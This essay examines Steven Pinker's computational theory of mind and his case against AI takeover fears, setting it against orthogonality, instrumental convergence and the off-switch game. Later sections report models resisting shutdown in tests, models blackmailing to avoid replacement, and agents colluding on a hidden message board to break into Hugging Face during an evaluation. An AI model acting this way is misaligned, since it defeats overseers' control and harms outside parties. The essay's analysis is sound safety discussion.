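# Steven Pinker's computational theory of mind and his views on AI risk

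## What Pinker means by saying that the mind computes

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University, known for his research on language and his popular books on the mind and human nature. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he defends the computational theory of mind, which holds that beliefs are information, thinking is computation, and motives are feedback processes that steer behaviour toward goals. He credits the theory to the mathematician Alan Turing, the computer scientists Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, and the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor. His own contribution was to combine it with evolutionary biology and later apply it to the debate over artificial intelligence, where he argues that machines can think but have no inherent reason to seize power.

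### From tree rings to reasoning

The theory addresses an old puzzle about how beliefs and desires can cause physical behaviour. Suppose a man called Bill boards a bus. The obvious explanation is that he wants to see his grandmother and believes that the bus goes to her house. If he had known that the route had changed, he would not have boarded, and no brain scan would predict his movements better than knowing what he wants and believes. Yet beliefs and desires have no weight, colour or smell, so it is hard to see how they could move his body. Pinker argues that an immaterial soul does not solve the puzzle, since nobody can explain how it would push on matter. A special property of brain tissue does not solve it either, because the same membranes and chemicals are found in the brains of every animal, and in brain tumours, without producing anything like human thought.

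Pinker bases his account on information, which he defines as a correlation between two things that results from a lawful process rather than chance. Information in this sense doesn't require a mind. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age because trees add rings as they get older, and footprints carry information about the animals that made them.

But a tree ring is also a physical object. It absorbs stain and reflects light, so it can set off a sensor. Pinker uses the word "symbol" for any piece of matter that both carries information about something and makes other things happen.

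He then imagines a machine that scans a stump and burns one mark into a plank for each ring. The machine moves to a smaller stump, from a tree that came down at the same time, and sands off one mark for each of its rings. If the first stump has 50 rings and the second has 20, the plank is left with 30 marks, which is the first tree's age when the second was planted. Neither stump has 30 rings, and no part of the machine has any notion of a tree. The answer is right because the designer matched the burning and sanding to valid arithmetic, in which subtracting the younger tree's age from the older tree's age gives the older tree's age when the younger one began. Pinker describes the result as "a machine that produces true conclusions from true premises".

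A contraption that does one sum proves little, so Pinker relies on Turing for the general case. Turing designed an imaginary device with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and prints them, and a fixed set of reflexes that depend on the current symbol and the device's current state. With the right reflexes, it can calculate any function that a step-by-step procedure can calculate, or derive true statements from other true statements by the rules of logic. One version, the universal Turing machine, can read a description of any other such machine and imitate it. Pinker concludes that, to the extent that thought consists of applying well-specified rules, a machine can think. This leaves open whether all thought works that way, which Fodor later questioned.

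### Beliefs, thinking and motives

The tree-ring machine reaches a conclusion but has no goals. The theory also covers motives, and Pinker (1999) summarizes the whole theory in *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*. In his account, beliefs and memories are information held in patterns of activity and structure in the brain. Thinking and planning are sequences of changes to those patterns. Wanting and trying are goal states that control the changes through feedback about the gap between the goal and the current situation. Bill's brain represents the goal of being at his grandmother's house, registers that he is not there, and uses stored information about buses to close the gap. He stops travelling when he arrives because the gap is gone.

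*How the Mind Works* illustrates this with a toy program. Its memory lists facts about a family: Bella is a parent of "Me", Gordie is Bella's sibling, and Gordie is male. Nothing in the list mentions uncles. A separate area for goals holds the question of whether Gordie is my uncle. The rest of the program is a set of simple reflexes, each of which writes or erases marks when a certain pattern of marks appears. The word for "uncle" in the goal area triggers a reflex that writes three smaller goals, which are to find the parents, find their siblings, and pick out the males. Other reflexes carry these out, and one of them ends by writing into memory that Gordie is an uncle. Because this line matches the question, a last reflex marks the question "Yes". Every reflex responds only to the shapes of the marks, much as a gumball machine responds to the size and weight of a coin, but the program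 deduces a fact that nobody put into it.

A "goal" in this sense is an inscription that keeps operations running until some condition holds, and it involves no feeling. Pinker says he is explaining intelligence, and he treats conscious experience as a separate problem that the theory does not solve.

### Why this is not a comparison with a desktop computer

Pinker claims that brains and computers are intelligent for some of the same reasons, just as lift and drag explain how both birds and aeroplanes fly, even though birds don't have jet engines. He is impatient with critics who point out that brains are unlike computers, because he agrees with them. The computers of 1997 did one thing at a time, quickly and reliably, whereas brains do millions of things at once with slow, noisy parts and have to assemble themselves.

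He does not think that the brain is a Turing machine either. Turing's device is far too slow and clumsy to use, and Pinker cites it only to show that some arrangement of physical parts can process symbols intelligently. Computation in his sense need not proceed in separate steps, and its symbols can be more or less active depending on how probable something is. A network of simple units whose activity varies smoothly also computes in this sense. Rapaport (2000), in a *Discussion Review* of the book, notes that Pinker treats connectionism, the modelling of thought with such networks, as one variety of the computational theory and not as a rival to it.

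Pinker argues in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that this notion, though broad, conflicts with several views that people hold. These include the views that intelligence comes from a soul, that only the biochemistry of neural tissue can produce it, and that nobody can understand it apart from a living person in a physical and social setting.

### Intelligence as the pursuit of goals

To define intelligence, Pinker asks what an alien would have to do for people to call it intelligent. It would have to act on rules with some basis in truth. An alien that saw three predators enter a cave and two come out, and then walked in, would not qualify. It would also have to want something. Without a goal to measure against, even a toadstool could be said to succeed perfectly at sitting where it sits. Pinker therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to attain goals in the face of obstacles" through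 decisions based on "rational (truth-obeying) rules".

The part about obstacles comes from the psychologist William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet, and the two look alike when nothing is in the way. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it indefinitely, whereas Romeo will climb a wall or find another way round it. Romeo's goal is fixed and he will change his path as often as he must to reach it, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it takes them to the magnet.

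Newell and Simon had already turned this into a procedure called means-ends reasoning, which Anderson explains in detail in *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993). The problem solver compares the present state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If the action is possible, the solver takes it. If something blocks it, removing the block becomes a subgoal, and the solver applies the same procedure to that subgoal.

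Newell and Simon's own example, from 1972, is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car won't work without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a subgoal. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one. That is a problem of communication, which a telephone solves, so finding a telephone becomes another subgoal. The parent wants the battery and the telephone only to get the child to school, and would drop both subgoals if a neighbour offered a lift.

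Experiments support the idea that people think this way. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, people who talk aloud as they play describe setting one subgoal in order to reach another, such as moving a disk that blocks the one they want to move. Anderson reports a strong correlation between the time people take over a move and the number of subgoals they have to set before making it. He also warns that not all human problem solving has this form. Pinker's definition does not require it to, since any method that finds new routes to a fixed end would satisfy the definition.

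### Two ideas that the theory does not contain

*How the Mind Works* has two other main ideas. One is specialisation, the claim that the mind consists of many faculties, each suited to particular problems. The other is natural selection, which Pinker says built those faculties and gave people their motives. He often combines all three ideas in a single phrase, such as when he calls the mind "a naturally selected system of organs of computation", so readers can easily assume that they depend on one another.

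A mind that computes need not have evolved or be specialised. The uncle-finding program computes in Pinker's full sense, and it did not evolve. The definition of computation also leaves open whether a mind should have one general method or two dozen special ones. In a 1999 lecture, published in 2001 as *How the Mind Works*, Pinker introduces computation, evolution and specialisation as separate ideas. He uses computation to explain how a physical thing can be intelligent at all, and the other two to explain why human intelligence has the particular shape it has. In his 2005 essay, he likewise says that evolution explains features of the mind that nobody could predict just from knowing that brains compute, such as the fact that children pick up speech without lessons but have to be taught to read.

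Rapaport's review supports this point. He complains that computation almost disappears from the book after the second chapter, and that much of the rest is about the human mind rather than minds in general. He remarks that robots seem unlikely to suffer from postpartum depression. The computational theory alone therefore does not support predictions about AI that rest on how humans evolved or how many faculties they have.

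### Fodor's objection

The best-known attack on the book came from one of the theory's founders. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) had spent decades developing the view that thinking is computation over mental representations (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor*). In his review of Pinker's book, *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism* (1998), Fodor still called Turing's idea the best thing cognitive science had found. But he rejected Pinker's evolutionary story outright and doubted that computation could explain all of thought. In 2000 he expanded the case into a book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*.

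Fodor argues that Turing's kind of computation is local. A machine can infer P from the form of "P and Q" alone. Much everyday reasoning instead requires a person to find the new beliefs that best fit what the senses report and everything he or she already believes. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. How well a belief fits depends on its simplicity and relevance, which are properties of a whole body of beliefs, and nobody knows how to determine them from the form of a single sentence. For example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow wrecks a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there, though the thought has the same form in both cases. A machine could in principle check every belief against every other, but no brain could plausibly do that each time it learns something. Fodor added that common sense is just what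 the computers we can build lack, which was a fair claim in 1998 but is not a safe premise now.

Pinker's 2005 reply to Fodor first addresses the meaning of "computation". Fodor had written as if Pinker's theory were that the mind is built like a Turing machine, but Pinker had never said that. Pinker also finds Fodor's sailing example weak, because even a crude program would check the wind before sailing and not before driving.

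In his more interesting replies, Pinker tries to narrow the gap from both sides. Fodor took most of his examples of abduction from the history of science, and Pinker objects that science is the work of thousands of people over centuries, with instruments, journals and critics to weed out mistakes. A single person deciding something in a few seconds does much worse. People buy shares, for example, because a brother-in-law recommended them. If common sense is a set of fallible shortcuts, a computational theory has less to explain.

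Pinker also points to constraint satisfaction networks, in which each unit stands for a possible fact and has a level of confidence. Units raise each other's confidence when their facts agree and lower it when they conflict. Each unit interacts only with its neighbours, but the network as a whole settles into a consistent state. Pinker's example is a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways. Each corner is ambiguous, but the network settles on one reading of the entire figure. He suggests that something similar could let a person thinking about liquid mercury recall that water is liquid only at some temperatures and conclude that metals need not be solid.

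This last step is a sketch. Pinker describes no network that reaches the conclusion about metals by reasoning, and he allows that all the current models may fail in the end. So Fodor is partly right, because nobody had a working theory of common sense in 2005, but he has not proved that one is impossible. Pinker remarks that it is unclear whether Fodor means that no Turing machine could perform abduction at all, or only that none could do it at human speed. The examples support at most the weaker claim, which counts against one design for a thinking machine but not against the others.

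### What follows for machines

If intelligence depends on how the parts of a system carry and transform information, then a system without neurons could also be intelligent. Pinker (2015) applied this conclusion to AI in a short essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, where he accepted that people could in principle build an information processor with all the powers of the human mind, or even greater ones. The theory directly supports the claim that such a processor could duplicate those powers. The claim that it could exceed them needs an extra, modest premise, that human brains are not already at the limit of what information processing can do. *How the Mind Works* had already noted that silicon circuits are faster than neural ones, though it added that a neural circuit can match larger patterns.

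Pinker did not expect it to happen, because there would probably never be enough sustained technological and economic motivation. He argued that inventing the car did not require anyone to copy the horse, and that a system that drives a car or predicts an epidemic has no need to attract a mate or avoid rotting meat. This is a forecast about what people will pay for, and it does not depend on his computational theory of mind. The analogy gives a good reason to think that nobody will build an artificial human being, with human appetites and disgusts. But cars outran horses without resembling them, so the analogy gives no reason to think that nobody will build a machine that thinks better than people do.

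## Goals as separate from intelligence, and the problem of subgoals

Pinker first applied his account of motives to robots in the opening chapter of *How the Mind Works*, where he discusses the three laws the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his stories. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

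Pinker thinks Asimov was right that a robot would need the third law, which requires it to protect itself. Self-preservation, he writes, "does not automatically emerge in a complex system", so engineers who want it have to build it in. It is just as easy to build a machine that lets itself fall apart, and many of the smartest machines of the 1990s were missiles that destroyed themselves on arrival. He is more puzzled by the first law, which forbids a robot to harm humans. A robot would need this rule only if something already inclined it to do harm, and he finds nothing in computation that would. Malevolence "does not come free with computation" any more than eyesight does. A word processor, for example, keeps formatting paragraphs as long as it works and does not become malevolent.

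The separation of goals from intelligence follows from the computational theory of mind, which places no limit on what a goal state can be. The uncle-finding program would work just as well if its goal were to find aunts. But by the same reasoning, a system can be intelligent without being kind or cautious.

### Why people want power

Pinker wrote in 2015 that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that people who fear a robot takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) explains why humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, also seek power. Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is a competition. Ancestors who beat their rivals to food and mates left more descendants, so human brains combine reasoning with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing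 resources". A designed machine does not have this evolutionary history, so expecting it to have the same ambitions confuses a circuit in one primate's brain with the nature of intelligence.

The argument works well against its main target, the analogy with human conquest. According to that analogy, people wiped out the dodo and colonists subjugated indigenous peoples, so a cleverer machine will do the same to us. If humans had motives that machines lack, their record is poor evidence of how machines will behave. That removes one reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show that a machine would be harmless. The argument also draws on evolutionary biology, and someone could accept everything Pinker says about computation but explain human ambition differently.

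The dodo is an odd example of dominance, because nobody was trying to defeat it. Sailors killed the birds for food, and the pigs and rats that came with the ships ate their eggs.

### The orthogonality thesis

The separation of goals from intelligence is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name given to it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Pinker recognises this as his own view. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), he told Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, that the term was a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction between goals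 and intelligence. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason can find the means to an end but cannot choose the end. Bostrom's thesis is a little more robust than Hume's view, because he argues that it would hold even if Hume were wrong about human motivation.

Pinker told Russell that reason alone supplies no moral goals, but that anyone who has to persuade others cannot get far by saying that only his own interests count because he is himself. Argument therefore pushes people toward treating everyone's interests alike. Pinker said this starts to work once "our interests depend on how others treat us". That condition would hold for a machine that needed human cooperation, but not for the machine people worry about, which would no longer need it.

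Pinker and Bostrom both treat goals as separate from intelligence, but they draw different conclusions. Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect a clever machine to want power, and Bostrom that there is no reason to expect it to care about people. Both can be right, because the premise is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Pinker's reassurance therefore also depends on engineers giving machines goals that people can live with.

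Bostrom's alarm also depends on premises that don't follow from orthogonality. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, states some of them explicitly. It argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. The last claim also depends on an explanation of why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would do harmful things.

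### A robot that fetches coffee

In 2015 Pinker asked whether an AI system would deliberately disable its safeguards, and replied, "Why would it want to?" Others had already proposed a reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, break into other machines and gather resources. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources.

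Russell gives the shortest version in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though it doesn't fear death or hate anyone and its designers gave it no survival instinct.

This is the means-ends reasoning that Pinker's theory of intelligence relies on. A working power supply is a subgoal for the robot only because it helps get the coffee, just as the parent in Newell and Simon's example wanted a telephone only to get the child to school. An off switch is an obstacle to the errand, like the wall in Romeo's way.

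In chapter 6 of *How the Mind Works*, Pinker argues that emotions set the brain's highest-level goals, and that each goal triggers a cascade of subgoals. Fear might set the goal of escaping a burning building, for example, and the person then works out that he needs to find the stairs. Evolution had to install the fear but not the thought about the stairs. If machines work the same way, somebody has to install the top-level goal and the machine derives the rest. Pinker's remark about Asimov's third law is therefore true of self-preservation as a final goal, but it leaves open whether a machine would adopt self-preservation as a subgoal.

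The strength of a robot's incentive to disable its off switch depends on the numbers. In an invented example, a robot has a 10% chance of being switched off before it finishes its task, and would otherwise succeed. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it disables the switch, it succeeds 98% of the time, because tampering goes wrong in 2% of cases. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a robot that cares only about the task will disable the switch, since 0.98 is more than 0.90. If the designers subtract 0.10 whenever it tampers, disabling the switch scores only 0.88, so the robot leaves it alone.

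Other goals can therefore outweigh the pressure that instrumental convergence describes, and to that extent Pinker's confidence in engineers is reasonable. But the penalty of 0.1 is only just large enough, since any penalty below 0.08 would have failed. If the chance of being switched off rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.80, and the robot tampers despite the penalty. The same happens if success is worth 10 instead of 1, because tampering then gains 0.8 while the penalty is still only 0.1. To set the penalty high enough, designers would have to know roughly how much the task will come to matter to the robot and how often people will want to interrupt it.

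Russell prefers a different remedy, a robot that is unsure what people want and treats an attempt to switch it off as information about that. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, analyses such a robot. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1. If it goes ahead regardless, the average value is 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops only the bad plans, the average rises to 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, although the reason weakens as it becomes more certain of the plan's value or comes to doubt the owner's judgement.

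### Pinker's replies

In the 2020 conversation, Pinker called the subgoal argument fallacious. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting the battery run down. An engineer could program a phone to whine and refuse instructions as its power ran low, but "we wouldn't buy one". A bee will die stinging an intruder because its programming serves the colony rather than the bee. So, he said, it is not true "by definition" that an intelligent system has to maximise its power or its survival.

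He is right about that, but the coffee argument doesn't need such a sweeping claim. A phone has no plan that its own shutdown would interrupt. The bee fits the argument fairly well, because its death helps the colony only if it first reaches the intruder. The missiles in the 1997 book fit too, since they are useless if shot down on the way. In both cases, survival is a subgoal that matters only until the target is reached.

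The remark about customers is more convincing. Firms will surely remove any resistance that buyers notice and dislike. But buyers also pay for software that keeps going when it meets obstacles, and a firm may not be able to sell software that overcomes every obstacle except the ones its customers want to keep.

When Russell compared superhuman AI with humans who outcompete chimpanzees, Pinker objected that Russell was again assuming that "systems that are smarter than us will therefore be in competition with us". The coffee robot example doesn't depend on that assumption. The robot's goal is to get the coffee its owner wants, and the two come into conflict only when the owner tries to switch it off. Russell had already complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish, whereas engineers currently build systems by setting an objective and having the machine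 optimise it.

Some of Pinker's critics think he has never heard of instrumental convergence. In comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an Alignment Forum discussion, one admirer of his books regretted that he had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with the idea. That is unfair, because he addressed it in his exchange with Russell, though only in its most extreme form. He also distrusts this way of arguing. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that debates about AI and extinction are "unmoored from evolutionary biology" and other real knowledge, and that they pile one dubious assumption on another. This is true of some scenarios, but the coffee argument makes only three assumptions, all of which experiments can check: that a system plans, that it can recognise its own shutdown as an obstacle,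 and that none of its other goals outweighs the advantage of preventing it.

The question of motives came up again in 2026, in Pinker's public exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his view that most of the doomsday scenarios are "preposterous". His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with one of them, the ending of a forecast called *AI 2027*, in which an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels and then kills the remaining humans because they have become "too much of an impediment". The AI in this scenario kills people to free up space, not out of a lust for domination. The evolutionary account of dominance doesn't apply to such scenarios, so scepticism about them has to rest on other grounds.

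### How general is the tendency?

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to formalize the intuition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals. A state that leads to many others has more power than a dead end.

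For example, suppose that an agent can either shut down for good or go through a door that leads to three other final outcomes, and that it cares only about where it ends up. If each of the four outcomes is given a random value, shutdown is the best only a quarter of the time, so the door is the better choice for three goals in four. The theorem is more general and doesn't depend on random values. For any assignment of values, if the environment has certain symmetries, the choice that keeps more outcomes available is at least as good under most ways of shuffling those values among the outcomes.

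This result supports Bostrom, but only under the theorem's assumptions that agents choose perfectly and that every shuffled goal counts equally toward "most." Real training doesn't produce perfect agents, and developers push hard toward some goals and away from others, as Pinker would expect. Also, an agent that goes through the door keeps its options open, but it doesn't necessarily take anything from anyone.

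The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow obtained a weaker result in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He too imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would rationally favour. He finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving the agent's present desires, and toward choices that leave more options for later. He finds no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and gathering resources, and concludes that the biases he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

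Gallow undermines the step from a few cases like the coffee robot to nearly all possible minds, but I don't read him as refuting the coffee robot example itself. The robot's desires are not random, since its one goal takes time to achieve and shutdown would prevent it. Most jobs that people give to machines are like that.

Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the concept has always been too unclear to predict anything about real systems. That is too harsh on the narrow version of the concept, which predicts that a system pursuing a task will sometimes interfere with a shutdown that would stop it from finishing.

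### Models that resist shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested that prediction in 2025. It gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems, and partway through, a message warned that the computer would soon shut down. The models had enough access to prevent this. In the first tests, the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's codex-mini prevented it in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Without that instruction, all three prevented it more often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did so, in 9 and 3 runs respectively.

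In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish extended the work and found resistance rates of up to 97%. The rates depended heavily on wording, including how clearly and strongly the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the original set-up and found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

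That makes a survival instinct an unlikely explanation, which fits Pinker's view. It also fits the subgoal argument, because the models had a task and a vague request to let something interrupt it, and many put the task first. Stating the priorities clearly works like the penalty in the robot example, but someone has to think of doing so, and Palisade still found models that interfered despite explicit instructions.

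An experiment at Anthropic fits neither account neatly. Lynch and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), placed models in a fictional company where they found out that a newer system would replace them. Many resorted to blackmail to prevent this, and some did so even when told that the replacement would pursue the same goals. A system that valued its survival only as a means to its goals should have had no reason to resist such a replacement. The models may have learned this behavior from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive. If so, a machine can acquire something like an evolved motive without having evolved, a possibility that Pinker's contrast between natural selection and design leaves out.

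### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these were staged tests of models that newer ones have since replaced. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

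That motive is nothing like an alpha male's, as one would expect from Pinker's evolutionary argument. But it does answer his question about why a machine would want to get past its safeguards. Knowing how the task was scored was useful for doing it, and the boundary kept the agents from learning this. In 2008, Omohundro had predicted that even a chess robot would try to break into other machines if nobody took precautions.

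Arepo objects to explaining the attack by instrumental convergence, and one incident cannot show that nearly all intelligent agents would behave this way. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, but the 700 that did were enough to break into another company.

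## Intelligence as many mechanisms, and the test of large language models

Pinker's second argument against an AI takeover is that even a machine that wanted power could not suddenly become clever enough to seize it, because intelligence is not a single substance that a machine can keep acquiring. This argument grew out of his view that the mind has many specialised faculties.

### A mind made of organs

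In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker compares the mind to the body. The heart is structured to pump blood and the lungs to exchange gases, so neither can do the other's job. His 2005 essay lists mental faculties for reasoning about space, number, probability, logic, physical objects, living things, artefacts and other minds. These faculties can work together. The concept of a tool, for example, combines the concept of an object with the concept of somebody's goal.

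To show why a mind would need such divisions, Pinker borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first version pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, without realising that the bomb is on the wagon too. The second considers every side effect of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still working out how many times the wheels will turn. The third tries to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and keeps listing things to ignore while the bomb ticks. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Specialisation is a partial solution, because each faculty limits what a thinker considers. In Pinker's example, someone who wants to know how a rock will bounce looks at its size and shape without considering what it might think.

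He also cites patients with brain damage. Some can no longer see motion, so tea pouring from a pot looks like an icicle. Others recognise objects but not faces. These cases are good evidence that adult human brains have specialised parts, but they reveal little about machines, which might do all these jobs with one mechanism or develop their own divisions through training.

In 1997, Pinker wrote that explanations of the mind which appeal to a "mind-bestowing elixir", such as culture or learning, sound hollow once one sees how hard the problems are (p. 19). A few pages later he predicted that psychologists would abandon "general intelligence" as biologists abandoned protoplasm, the all-purpose living jelly they once used to explain cells.

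### From the elixir to Laplace's demon

Two decades later he used the same image to argue against the idea of superintelligence. In an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he calls it a fallacy to treat intelligence as an elixir that can solve any problem. In his 2019 essay, he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain.

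The essay compares the imagined superintelligence to Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. Pinker argues that no real system could do this. It would have to learn about objects and people by interacting with them, one domain at a time and only as fast as events happen, so a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person wouldn't learn a million times faster. Reading the whole internet wouldn't make it omniscient, because the internet is finite and there is no end to what can be known.

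The computational theory of mind doesn't support the claim that intelligence must consist of separate gadgets, since a universal Turing machine can run any set of rules, and one system could hold as many gadgets as its memory allows. The theory gives some support to the claim about knowledge, because on Pinker's definition of information, a system can know about the world only through some causal contact with it. But the theory doesn't specify how much contact a system needs, or how much a clever system could infer from a little.

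A contraption of gadgets could still be formidable if its gadgets for science, persuasion and programming were better than ours, even if they had nothing in common. A reader commenting on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the case for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, still works and is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of capacities.

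### Neural networks and the person alive at noon

In 1997 Pinker also doubted that neural networks alone could explain thought. He used the word "connectoplasm" for a hypothetical all-purpose mass of simple connected units that learns from examples and has little other structure. Such a network is good at associating features that occur together, but he argued that it has trouble representing distinct individuals and who did what to whom. If it only switches on units for "dog", "man" and "bites", it represents "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" in the same way.

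This was a doubt about one kind of computation. In 2005 Pinker agreed with Fodor that the networks most popular with psychologists could not represent the logical structure of a sentence, and he recommended hybrids of networks and explicit symbols. Today's large language models, which learn by predicting text, are more structured than the networks of the 1990s and have machinery for relating each word to the others in a passage. But they have no separate built-in faculties for objects, numbers or people, so they are a fair test of how far general-purpose learning can go.

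In the first chapter of *How the Mind Works*, Pinker lists facts that everyone knows without being taught. One is that if Sheila is alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., she was also alive at noon. He writes that no database could hold all such facts, so an intelligent system needs a shorter list of core truths and rules for deducing the rest.

For 25 years, Pinker opened his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI still lacked common sense. In *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (Harvard Gazette, February 2023), he said he had been terrified that ChatGPT would make this part of the lecture obsolete. He asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it replied that there was no information about noon. Pinker concluded that ChatGPT didn't grasp that people live continuously, because no text it had seen said so explicitly.

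The leading models now answer questions like this without difficulty. Perhaps their training produced something like the core truths and rules that Pinker thought necessary. If so, he was right about what common sense requires. But nobody had to write the rules down, so the example is now a much weaker argument against learning from text.

That doesn't mean children learn in the same way. In his 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker pointed out that children speak fairly well after three years, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words of text, which would take about 10,000 years to say aloud. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, though a language model can learn from text alone. These facts still support the view that people have some specialised equipment for language, but they don't show that a machine needs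 the same equipment to reach a similar level of skill.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The debate began with an argument between Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus over whether larger language models would stop making silly mistakes. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay on the question and Aaronson's reply. Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

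Pinker objected mainly to the idea of artificial general intelligence, which he called meaningless. A basketball strategy is intelligent for a team that wants to win but stupid for one that wants to throw the game, and it may be clever under professional rules but not college ones. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that the future would bring "better and better gadgets" but no omnipotent algorithm.

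Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but he gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, at a thousand times its normal speed. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours. If sped-up versions of other great minds joined it, together they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. The example relies on the computational theory of mind, which Pinker accepts and which implies that such a simulation is possible in principle.

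Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas. In the early 1950s Einstein proposed a world government as the remedy for impending self-destruction, and producing that advice in seconds would not make it any better. Pinker added that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster barely helps. For example, if each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up extends the search by only about ten units, because doubling ten times gives 1,024.

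Aaronson called this a switcheroo, and he was right. The simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding the few theories worth considering, and the computer would only make him faster. The remark about world government shows that he would not be wise about everything, but a machine that did physics a thousand times faster than Einstein would still be extraordinary.

Pinker's better reply was that faster thinking would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. Suppose a discovery takes six months of thought and six months of experiments. Speeding up the thought a thousandfold cuts it to a few hours, but the experiments still take six months, so the discovery comes only about twice as fast. If thinking were 99% of the work, the discovery would come about 90 times faster with the same speedup. The benefit of faster thinking therefore depends on the subject,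 and a subject that needs no experiments gets the full speedup.

### Does g matter for AI?

A second round followed in July 2022, after the writer Sarah Constantin noticed an apparent inconsistency. Pinker defends the general factor of intelligence, or g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If g measures something real in people, why couldn't a machine have much more of it?

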